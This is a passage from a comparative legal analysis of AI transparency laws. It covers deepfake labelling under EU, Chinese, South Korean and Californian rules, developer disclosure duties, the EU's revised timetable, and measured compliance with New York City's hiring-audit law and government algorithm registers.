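Colorado's draft rules show that a borrowed phrase can take on a different meaning even without a difference in legal culture. Like Regulation B, they reject a reason that merely cites the company's "internal standards or policies". But they would accept "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough, while Regulation B rejects a bare statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The two might be compatible if Colorado means an outside bureau's score that the lender used as one factor among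 several. Whether they are compatible matters in practice because a federal notice counts in Colorado only if it also meets the state's requirements. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* omits this condition when it describes the overlap.

Functional equivalence works better here than shared text. The American letter and the CJEU's account of how different data would change the result share no wording, but a borrower can learn from either one what counted against her. Lenders in both places probably use similar models and can identify the main factors with similar tools.

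The right to sue may matter more than any of this wording. An American borrower who is refused a loan can take the lender to court, and lenders have written their refusal letters with that risk in mind for decades. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before acting. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need four-tenths of one extra employee. A tenant who is rejected by her landlord's software and never receives the notice can report this to the department, but it may not take up her case.

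## Rules on labelling AI output and on disclosure by model developers

Someone who thinks a fake video of a politician is real has no reason to ask for an explanation. Labelling laws therefore require companies and publishers to identify AI output without being asked. Legislators have to decide who attaches the label, whether people or only software can read it, and who may remove it. They also have to decide whether developers must tell the public, their customers or a regulator how they built a model.

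### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 covers four situations, as Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues explain in *Transparency as Architecture* (2026):

- Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it.
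- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by their physical features must tell the people concerned.
- Deployers who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text about matters of public interest, must disclose that AI made or altered them. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

An ordinary viewer therefore sees a label only if a deployer adds one. The Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so an advertising agency must label a deepfake it publishes, but a teenager who posts one as a joke need not.

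Specialists disagree about what the marking duty requires. Schmitt and colleagues think providers must add both a mark that people can understand and one that software can read. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, leaves visible labels to deployers. According to the law firm PLMJ, providers should only offer a function for adding them. The Commission's reading fits the text better, since the paragraph on providers mentions only a machine-readable format. But the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are not binding either, and the Court of Justice has final authority on interpretation, as William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* (2026) points out.

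Article 50 leaves room for such disagreements because it does not specify a fixed technical format. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as this is technically feasible, but the Act does not define these words. Schmitt and colleagues describe some practical problems. One company's software may not detect another company's watermark, a signal hidden in the content. Compressing or cropping an image can destroy the watermark. If a developer trains a new model on marked images, the model may learn the watermark as part of the picture. A country that copied Article 50 without the code and the technical standards would have to solve these problems itself.

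The code also covers the removal of marks, which Article 50 does not mention. *EU AI transparency code of practice June 2026* (2026), by IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, quotes the signatories' promise to keep the existing metadata (information stored in a file about the file) of marked files fed into their systems, where technically feasible. Signatories must also forbid their users to strip metadata deliberately. But they are not responsible for users who do so anyway, and the code only encourages online platforms to preserve the marks, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*.

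### China, South Korea and California

China began regulating labels before the EU did. Its rules on "deep synthesis", or realistic synthetic media, have applied since January 2023. Detailed labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory national standard for the placement and content of labels.

Under the 2025 measures, a service must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead the public. It must also store a hidden label in the file's metadata, containing the provider's name or code and a number for the content. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms check each file's metadata and, if it shows that the content is AI-generated, tell viewers so. If only the person posting the file declares it, the platform tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated. If there is no metadata label or declaration but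 the platform detects signs of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated.

Nobody in China may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or supply tools for doing so. However, if a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the service may provide one, as long as it first makes the user responsible for labelling the copy and then keeps a record of the request for at least six months.

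South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer AI products or services to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and to label its output. A realistic fake needs a notice or label that users can clearly recognise. For other output, a company can use a machine-readable mark if it also tells the user that AI made the content. The maximum fine for failing to give the advance notice is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

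California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool that detects content from their own system. The Act does not cover text. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the starting date to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect. From 2027, it also requires large platforms to let viewers see the hidden information and prohibits them from knowingly removing it.

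| Law | Who must act | Visible label | Machine-readable mark | Rules on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Providers and professional deployers | Deepfakes and some public-interest text | Most generated content, including text | None in the Act; the voluntary code restricts removal |
| China, 2025 measures | AI services, platforms and people who post content | Content that could mislead the public | Required in the file's metadata | Malicious removal is illegal; users can request a copy without the visible label |
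| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies offering AI products or services | Realistic fakes | Can replace a visible label on other output if the company also gives a notice | None for users |
| California, SB 942 as amended | Large providers, and large platforms from 2027 | The user decides | Images, video and audio | Platforms may not knowingly strip marks from 2027; no ban on users |

Suppose a man uses a popular app to make a realistic video of his mayor announcing that the tap water is unsafe, and posts it as a joke. In China, the app must add a visible label, the man must declare that the video is synthetic, and the platform must check. In South Korea, the company behind the app must make the fake recognisable, but the AI Basic Act does not stop the man from cropping out the label. In the EU, the file must carry a hidden mark, but the man need not add a visible label because he is not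 a professional deployer. California also requires a hidden mark and lets the man decide whether to add a visible label. His neighbours would be much more likely to see a warning in China than in the EU or California, although all four laws cover the video.

The hidden marks also serve different purposes in China and California. Chinese law requires internet companies to verify users' identities, so the police could use the content number, the provider's name and the service's records to trace a video to the person who made it. California's law bars the detection tool from revealing personal information found in a file. If a country copied China's metadata format without its identity rules, the mark would still show that AI made the video but would be much less useful for finding that person. This supports Teubner's claim that a borrowed rule depends on the law around it, even a rule as technical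 as a file format.

The spread of labelling laws only partly supports the convergence position. Four very different legal systems now require companies to identify synthetic media, as one would expect if countries were responding to the same problem. But China acted before the EU, so the spread was not simply a matter of copying EU law. The laws also differ on whether ordinary viewers should see a label.

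Giardini, Fischer and Fritz (2024), in *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On*, warned that partial rules can give people a false sense of security. A viewer who is used to labels may assume that an unlabelled video is real. Someone who watches videos from several countries would have to know each country's exemptions to interpret a missing label correctly.

### What developers publish and what only regulators see

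Developers of general-purpose models can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to meet the EU's documentation duties. Under the code, a developer keeps each version of its documentation for ten years after the model's release and has 14 days to answer a request from a firm that builds on the model, according to *Global AI Governance Overview*.

Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Those that sign the code write a safety framework explaining how they will do this, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The code asks them to publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

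In the Commission's template for the public summary of training content, developers give the main types of data and list the most heavily used web domains. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish its summary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, by contrast requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

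California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not. Developers send it summaries of their risk assessments for models used inside the company, and normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The governor signed the law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's model more closely. Like the Californian local governments that copied one another's surveillance rules, New York borrowed from lawmakers who work under the same federal constitution and use much of the same legal vocabulary.

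Californian and EU law look most alike on training data, since both require a public summary. California's AB 2013, also in force since January 2026, requires some information that the EU template treats differently, such as whether the data include personal information and when the developer collected them. It covers generative AI systems offered to Californians, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's system can also have to publish a summary. But the law has no official template, so summaries could range from three sentences to three pages. It also has no exception for trade secrets, and xAI has challenged it in court, as it did Colorado's first AI law.

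| Law | What the public sees | What business customers get | What only the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code for general-purpose models | A summary of the training content, and sometimes of the safety framework | Documentation for firms building on the model | Full documentation on request; the unredacted safety framework |
| California, SB 53 | The safety framework, with redactions, and a report on each new model | No separate duty | Risk summaries for internal models; incident reports |
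| California, AB 2013 | A summary of the training data | No separate duty | Nothing further |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | The safety framework | No separate duty | Incident reports |

A "safety framework" appears in both the EU and Californian systems, but despite the similar titles, the documents are useful to different readers. A journalist who wants to know how a company tests its model for help with biological weapons would probably learn more from the Californian documents, while a regulator would learn more from the European ones. Californian publication can also help people elsewhere, because anyone can read a company's website, whereas a confidential document in Brussels does not directly help a regulator in Nairobi.

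### A changed timetable

The EU has also changed when its transparency duties begin. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before much of the AI Act was due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the following dates.

| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notices and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
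| Machine-readable marks, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The grace period for marking AI output has just ended. Breaches of Article 50 can now cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

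The EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The criticism is fair for the high-risk rules, whose content has mostly survived. But the sixteen-month delay matters more to someone applying for a job in 2027 than a change in wording would.

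Some systems may escape the high-risk rules for longer. If a company starts selling a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling that version after the rules begin, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. Employers who buy the program might never receive the instructions for use that Article 13 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

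The Regulation also removed the Commission's power to make the two codes of practice generally valid across the EU. According to the Regulation, the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. Yet the Commission says it will focus on signatories' adherence to the labelling code when it enforces Article 50. The code could therefore work much like a binding rule for signatories, although they can leave it.

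These changes complicate comparisons between the EU and countries that borrow its rules. A legislature that copied the 2024 text would have copied dates and powers that the EU has since abandoned. If a country's companies produce no documentation for high-risk systems in 2027, this would not show that the borrowed rules had failed, because European companies may not be producing any either.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

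Most countries have no leading AI developer to regulate, and their laws get less attention than those of California, China and the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a working paper, examines what such places have done. It covers the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. Its figures describe the rules as of 30 July 2026.

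Five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills in full and recorded provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. AI tools helped find and classify many of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. If a full search of an area found nothing, the researchers recorded that, so readers could distinguish a country without a rule from one that nobody had checked.

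Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of them (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own, including France and Germany, whose binding rules come from the EU. Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force", meaning that most address the same subjects but few oblige a developer to do anything.

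Few of the rules would give regulators information about models. Less than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and 65% expressly do not. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are in binding law. The paper's abstract probably overstates the point when it says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, because the detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a duty.

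The 22% figure is the share of provisions that are binding, not the share of countries with binding rules. It does not imply that governments could enforce the other provisions if they tried harder. A government that publishes a lot of guidance lowers its percentage without weakening its laws. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions, of which twelve are binding, but none of those twelve places a duty on developers of general-purpose models. The number of binding duties on developers, which is very small, is a better measure than the percentage.

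The claim of convergence in form also needs some caution. The researchers chose the four areas in advance, drawing partly on the AI Act and on work by the OECD and the G7. They then looked for provisions that fitted these areas, so any provision they found was bound to fall into a shared category. This resembles the circularity that Michaels describes in the functional method, but it is less serious because the researchers also recorded absences. South Africa had no qualifying provisions, and Peru and Switzerland had only prohibitions.

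The wording of the rules is weaker evidence of convergence than the subjects they cover. No other jurisdiction in the sample names general-purpose AI models as a separate legal class, as the EU does. Lawmakers elsewhere have been more willing to borrow the EU's high-risk category. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would place demanding duties on developers, but none has become law. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they did not expect their country's bill to pass in its present form. One of them described it as closely modelled on the AI Act.

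Non-binding rules can still change behaviour. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies disclose their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert the researchers interviewed. Chilean customers may therefore get the same notice that Article 50 requires in Spain. A Japanese expert said that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Each account comes from a single interview, but they are a reason not to assume that the 78% of provisions outside binding law are useless.

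The study did not examine labels or training-data summaries, and it covers what the rules require rather than what companies do, so its findings are indirect evidence about the duties in Article 50. They suggest that a law requiring companies to label deepfakes will be easier for other countries to adopt than one requiring companies to open their models to a regulator. A labelling rule can apply to a local app company or advertising agency. A country without a leading AI developer must get information about the most capable models from foreign companies, and may have few ways to pressure them if they refuse.

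## What the first AI transparency laws have produced

Few AI transparency duties are old enough to have measured results, and most of the measurements come from places that wrote their own rules. These measurements are a useful baseline because if a duty falls short in the city or country that created it, the transfer between legal systems can't fully explain why it falls short elsewhere.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways transparency duties can fail. A law has a specification gap if the information it requires could not serve the law's purpose even if everyone complied. It has an enforcement gap if nobody makes companies disclose the information or checks that it is true. It has an impact gap if the information comes out but changes nothing, perhaps because people can't understand it or have no better product to choose.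 A country that copies a law with a specification gap copies the gap too, while an enforcement gap depends mostly on the country's own regulator.

### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor audit it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

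The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents in late 2023 as a job seeker would. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking at its website and its pages on two job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

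These numbers don't prove widespread noncompliance. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One employer might therefore have to publish an audit while another using the same software would not. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

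Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published no audit and outsiders can't tell why. The employer may not use an automated hiring tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be withholding a bad result. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law.

A longer search also found few audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

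### What the city did about it

The law's scope was vague, and the city also enforced it badly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit by the New York state comptroller of the first two years of enforcement. The responsible department waited for complaints, but when auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached that department.

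The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems. Because the documents were the same, the law's vague scope can't explain the difference, which makes this the clearest evidence of an enforcement gap in any AI law measured so far. The auditors also found that the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

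The department accepted most of the recommendations and now has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions. A second count of audits would be a better guide than this forecast, which a law firm wrote for its business clients.

If results depend on local demand for information, New York should have been a favourable place for this law, because it is rich and has plenty of lawyers, journalists and campaigners. But according to Wright and colleagues, the law gives job seekers no right to sue, and applicants who never learn that a tool scored them have nothing to complain about. The researchers knew of no complaints to the department when they published. Demand for information probably depends on the law's design as well as on the society around it.

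### Documents that are hard to use

The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and they often ran out of time. The reports they found were mostly tables of ratios, and none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

The results in those reports were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may be fair, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

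Even an accurate ratio can mislead if many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity, which Gerchick and colleagues found to be common. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a reassuring ratio of 0.9. It also advances 15 of another 60 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 60 were women, the tool advanced 60 of 160 women, and the ratio is 0.75. The true figure is probably in between, but a reader can't work it out from the summary.

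Old audits can also disappear. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers and auditors posted each year's report at the same web address as the last one. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report because it disappeared before they saved a proper copy.

California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to summarise their training data, has produced better formal compliance. By early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had posted statements. Shen and colleagues describe OpenAI's as short and general. Google covers products ranging from advertising to YouTube in one brief statement and acknowledges that the data may include copyrighted material. Anthropic wrote the most detailed statement and tried to address every item in the law. Yet Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

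Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to answer a novelist who asks whether they trained a model on her book. California's law also became weaker in the legislature. An early version required "a description" of the datasets, which became "a high-level summary" after industry objections.

AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general can probably enforce it under California's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff would have to show that she lost money because a company failed to disclose something, and showing that the company had used her work would not be enough.

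Developers also have a reason to stay vague, since a frank summary could help copyright owners sue them. New York employers have a similar reason not to publish their audits. They can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day for not publishing, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case worth far more. Both incentives come from American litigation, so a country that copied either law but had fewer lawsuits might get franker documents than the United States does.

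Fear of penalties can also lead companies to disclose too much. Shen and colleagues mention that after an American rule required companies to declare sesame as an allergen, they listed it in more foods because over-reporting was safer. A developer could likewise say that its data may contain every kind of protected material, which would be true but useless.

### Registers of government algorithms

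Public bodies in the United Kingdom use a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe their algorithmic tools, what the tools are for and how they affect decisions. The government publishes the completed records on one website. There were 59 records in May 2025, up from about six a year earlier, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

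The number of records grew after the government made the standard compulsory for central departments. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a later total of 125 records, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an unofficial compilation, has 136 from 73 public bodies. Departments also met a target to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified by March that year.

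The requirement is government policy with no statute behind it, but it has been more successful than New York's binding law at getting documents published. Part of the reason is surely that ministers can order their own departments to comply. A single form, a single website and a list of known tools to work through probably helped too.

The target covered only tools that the departments had found themselves and left out their associated public bodies, so meeting it is less impressive than it sounds. Outsiders had been finding tools without the official records. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had already listed more than fifty automated government systems when its *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* appeared in 2024. Compiling the list had taken laborious research, including freedom-of-information requests.

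The British records may also do little for the people the tools affect. In March 2026, the government analysed how well the records increase public understanding and trust, according to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Six months later, a parliamentary committee reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often don't know when AI is being used in ways that affect them. The committee was looking at businesses as well as public bodies, so this is only indirect evidence about the records. Public Law Project had suggested that public bodies link to the records wherever people encounter or are affected by a tool.

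The Netherlands has a better measure of how many systems go unregistered. In 2024 its Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems, including experiments. Only about 5% were in the national algorithm register, which no statute then required the organisations to use. The organisations reported their own systems, so 433 may be too low.

New York City's government also relies on self-reporting. City & State (2026) reported in August that a state audit had found the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 and still depended on its agencies to declare their own AI tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Both statements can be true, because agencies can declare more tools and still leave others out.

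Australia's federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. Researchers led from the University of Sydney found that many of these statements were hard to locate or gave little information (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). They recommended putting the statements in one place, naming the bodies that must publish them, considering consequences for those that don't, and rewriting the standard so that agencies can't meet it with an empty formality (Region, 2026). The same recommendations would apply to New York's hiring law with little change.

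China's registers are harder to compare with these. In August 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China published its first list of registered recommendation algorithms, which briefly described 30 of them. By the end of 2024, it had also registered 302 generative AI services. Companies have a strong motive to register because they need the regulator's acceptance to offer such services to the public, whereas a New York employer can keep hiring without disclosing anything. But readers can't tell from the total how many services never registered, and the lists give them far less information than the regulator receives.

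### Whether borrowing makes a difference

New York, California, Britain and the Netherlands did not simply copy these duties from another country. Australia's statements resemble the British records, but that doesn't prove Australia borrowed the idea. Legal transplantation is therefore a much weaker explanation for the failures measured so far. If another city adopted New York's definition of a hiring tool, it would probably get null compliance too. A researcher who counted the missing audits there could easily blame the transplant for a defect in the original law.

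The evidence doesn't show that borrowing a transparency duty is harmless. A duty that works badly in its original legal system might work even worse in one that borrows it, and finding out requires measurements from both.

There is very little data on how well borrowed AI laws work. South Korea's AI Basic Act shares some ideas with the EU's Act, but the government is not yet imposing fines, so poor compliance there would be weak evidence about the effects of borrowing. Other countries' bills modelled on the EU's Act have not become law. Public Law Project compared the rules for public bodies in Canada, the EU, France, Japan and the United States, and found that some had vague requirements and gaps in enforcement. It relied on the rules and reports of their effects, and did not test compliance itself.

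The most informative comparison now is probably between Portugal and Brazil. They share a language, and Brazil modelled its right to information about automated decisions closely on the GDPR, which applies in Portugal. Researchers could adapt the freedom-of-information audits by having people who were refused loans by automated means ask their lenders for an explanation, all in the same words. Choosing lenders that admit to automated refusals would avoid New York's problem of not knowing whom the law covers. The researchers would then record whether each lender ignored the request, sent a general text or named the factors that had counted against the applicant. If 60% of lenders replied in one country and 40% in the other, about a hundred requests in each country would usually be enough to detect the difference, provided each went to a different lender.

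Similar results in the two countries would be strong evidence that the transplant did not weaken the rule. Worse results in Brazil would be harder to interpret, since Brazil is poorer and its data-protection authority is young. To separate these causes, the researchers could also send requests under Brazil's 1990 consumer code, which lets people see the records that companies hold about them. Brazilian lenders and judges have long been familiar with it. If lenders answered those requests but ignored the ones based on the newer right, unfamiliarity with the borrowed rule would be a plausible reason. If they ignored both, the cause would more likely be the lenders themselves or weak enforcement.

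## Whether companies follow one standard in every market

A Brazilian lender usually deals only with Brazilian customers and regulators, but OpenAI and Google sell the same models in Brazil and Portugal. If they follow European rules in both countries, the differences between the Brazilian and Portuguese statutes matter much less for those models. Under Bradford's theory, this should happen only if a company can't easily offer different versions of its product in different markets. Researchers disagree about whether AI companies can do this easily.

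### Why AI rules may not spread as the GDPR did

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that they can, in an article called *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*, which Schwab and colleagues summarise in their literature review. To comply with the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems they used to process and store personal data and to ask for consent. After that, they had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for the rest of the world.

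AI companies, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documentation, such as risk assessments and disclosures, for each market. Training the model is expensive, but maintaining two levels of documentation costs little. A company can therefore give European customers the full set and everyone else only what local law requires, so the strictest rule won't necessarily spread to other markets.

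Christoph makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models. Safety rules may eventually require companies to change the model itself, and EU rules could then shape practice worldwide if the EU specifies them early enough.

The contrast with the GDPR is probably too sharp. Storage and consent systems were expensive to duplicate, but companies could always easily grant the GDPR's individual rights in some markets and not others. A credit bureau that explains scores to customers in Vienna, as the CJEU now requires, can still refuse to explain them in a country without that right. This makes the GDPR a weaker example of a global standard than Christoph suggests, but it supports his conclusion about AI documentation.

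### Rules that change the model

Iradukunda (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety*, which Schwab and colleagues also summarise. Iradukunda argues that companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice will apply it everywhere, because its safety measures all apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and customising a model for each market would be expensive.

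Some of the Code's measures, as *Global AI Governance Overview* describes them, have effects outside the EU. One way to reduce risk is to filter the training data, and a developer that removes dangerous material to satisfy the EU also removes it for users in Nairobi. The copyright rules require signatories to respect a website's technical signals against scraping wherever the site is based, so a Brazilian newspaper that blocks AI crawlers should benefit too.

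Companies can confine other measures to Europe. If a developer finds a model's risks unacceptable, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market. Under the AI Act, "the market" means the EU market, so the developer could still sell the model elsewhere. It could also use different output filters, or different limits on who may use the model, in each country. The Code's transparency chapter is about documents, which are the easiest thing to vary by market.

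The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. South Korea's threshold is 10^26, and the model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 calculations and releases the same version in both markets. It has to assess the model for the EU but not for South Korea. Korean users would get any changes the developer made after its tests, but the Korean government would have no right to the resulting report under these rules.

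Christoph's exception covers much of what Iradukunda describes, so the two mainly disagree about whether the Code already makes developers change their models. That depends partly on how strictly the AI Office applies the Code. Iradukunda also notes that the AI Office has too few resources for its task, so developers may end up leading the Code's implementation. The worldwide standard could then be little more than what developers were already doing.

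### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, are not on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gave a higher number when the list first appeared, but all the big companies it named are still listed.

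Signing the EU's code of practice is mostly evidence of how a company wants to deal with the EU. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes, and have to show that they comply in some other way, which is harder. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A company could therefore have good reasons to sign even if it didn't plan to change anything it does in Brazil.

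xAI rejected the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright, and it has also challenged California's law on training-data summaries in court. It may simply object to disclosing its data, whoever asks. If so, xAI would be following one standard in every market, but that standard would be to disclose as little as possible. Bradford's mechanism assumes that a company that wants a single standard will choose the strictest one, but the company may prefer to fight the strict rules.

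Developers now risk more by fighting transparency duties in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the Office expects developers either to have signed the Code or to comply with all three of its chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU, so this is a first-hand account. The requests may well lead to better documentation, but only the AI Office is entitled to the answers.

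### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company using one document for several laws. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework, available worldwide, that explains how its safety practices meet both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code (OpenAI, 2026).

A reader in Nairobi can probably read OpenAI's new document more because of California's law than because of the EU's rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, while the EU's Code asks for a public summary only in some cases. OpenAI also says that its own Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, remains the basis for how it manages serious risks. The new document may therefore mostly describe, in the terms of two laws, what the company already did.

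On 31 July, two days before the Commission's new powers took effect, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) stated that the company had strengthened its work on safety and transparency in line with the EU framework. This is some evidence that EU law changed OpenAI's practices, although the company had an obvious reason to say this to European readers.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that "experimentalist governance" describes the AI Act's influence abroad better than the Brussels Effect does. In experimentalist governance, regulators set broad goals, let companies and local authorities try different ways of meeting them, and revise the rules based on the results. OpenAI's framework fits this model fairly well, since the company's methods came first and may shape what regulators expect.

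OpenAI splits some of its documentation by market. Its help page for customers, *EU AI Act: OpenAI Resources and Customer Guidance*, covers only the European law and reminds them that they are responsible for their own compliance. Christoph would expect this, because a page of guidance takes little effort to write and has no use in a country without the Act.

Training-data summaries are harder to classify. Readers in any country can see the statements that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted online for California's AB 2013. But the EU's template requires the most heavily used web domains, while California requires other details, such as when the developer first used each dataset. Because each law requires something the other doesn't, a developer subject to both has to combine the two lists or write two summaries. The EU summaries of older models aren't due until August 2027. Once developers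 have published both, anyone could compare them to see whether a company discloses more to comply with one law than with the other.

### What Meta did in Britain

A company can easily attach different legal documents to the same product, as Meta did with Muse, its recently launched AI agent for consumers. *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, 2026) compares the British and American terms of service and finds that the British terms give consumers far more protection and make Meta liable for more of the agent's mistakes. These terms concern liability rather than transparency, but Meta could vary its privacy notices or explanations by country just as easily.

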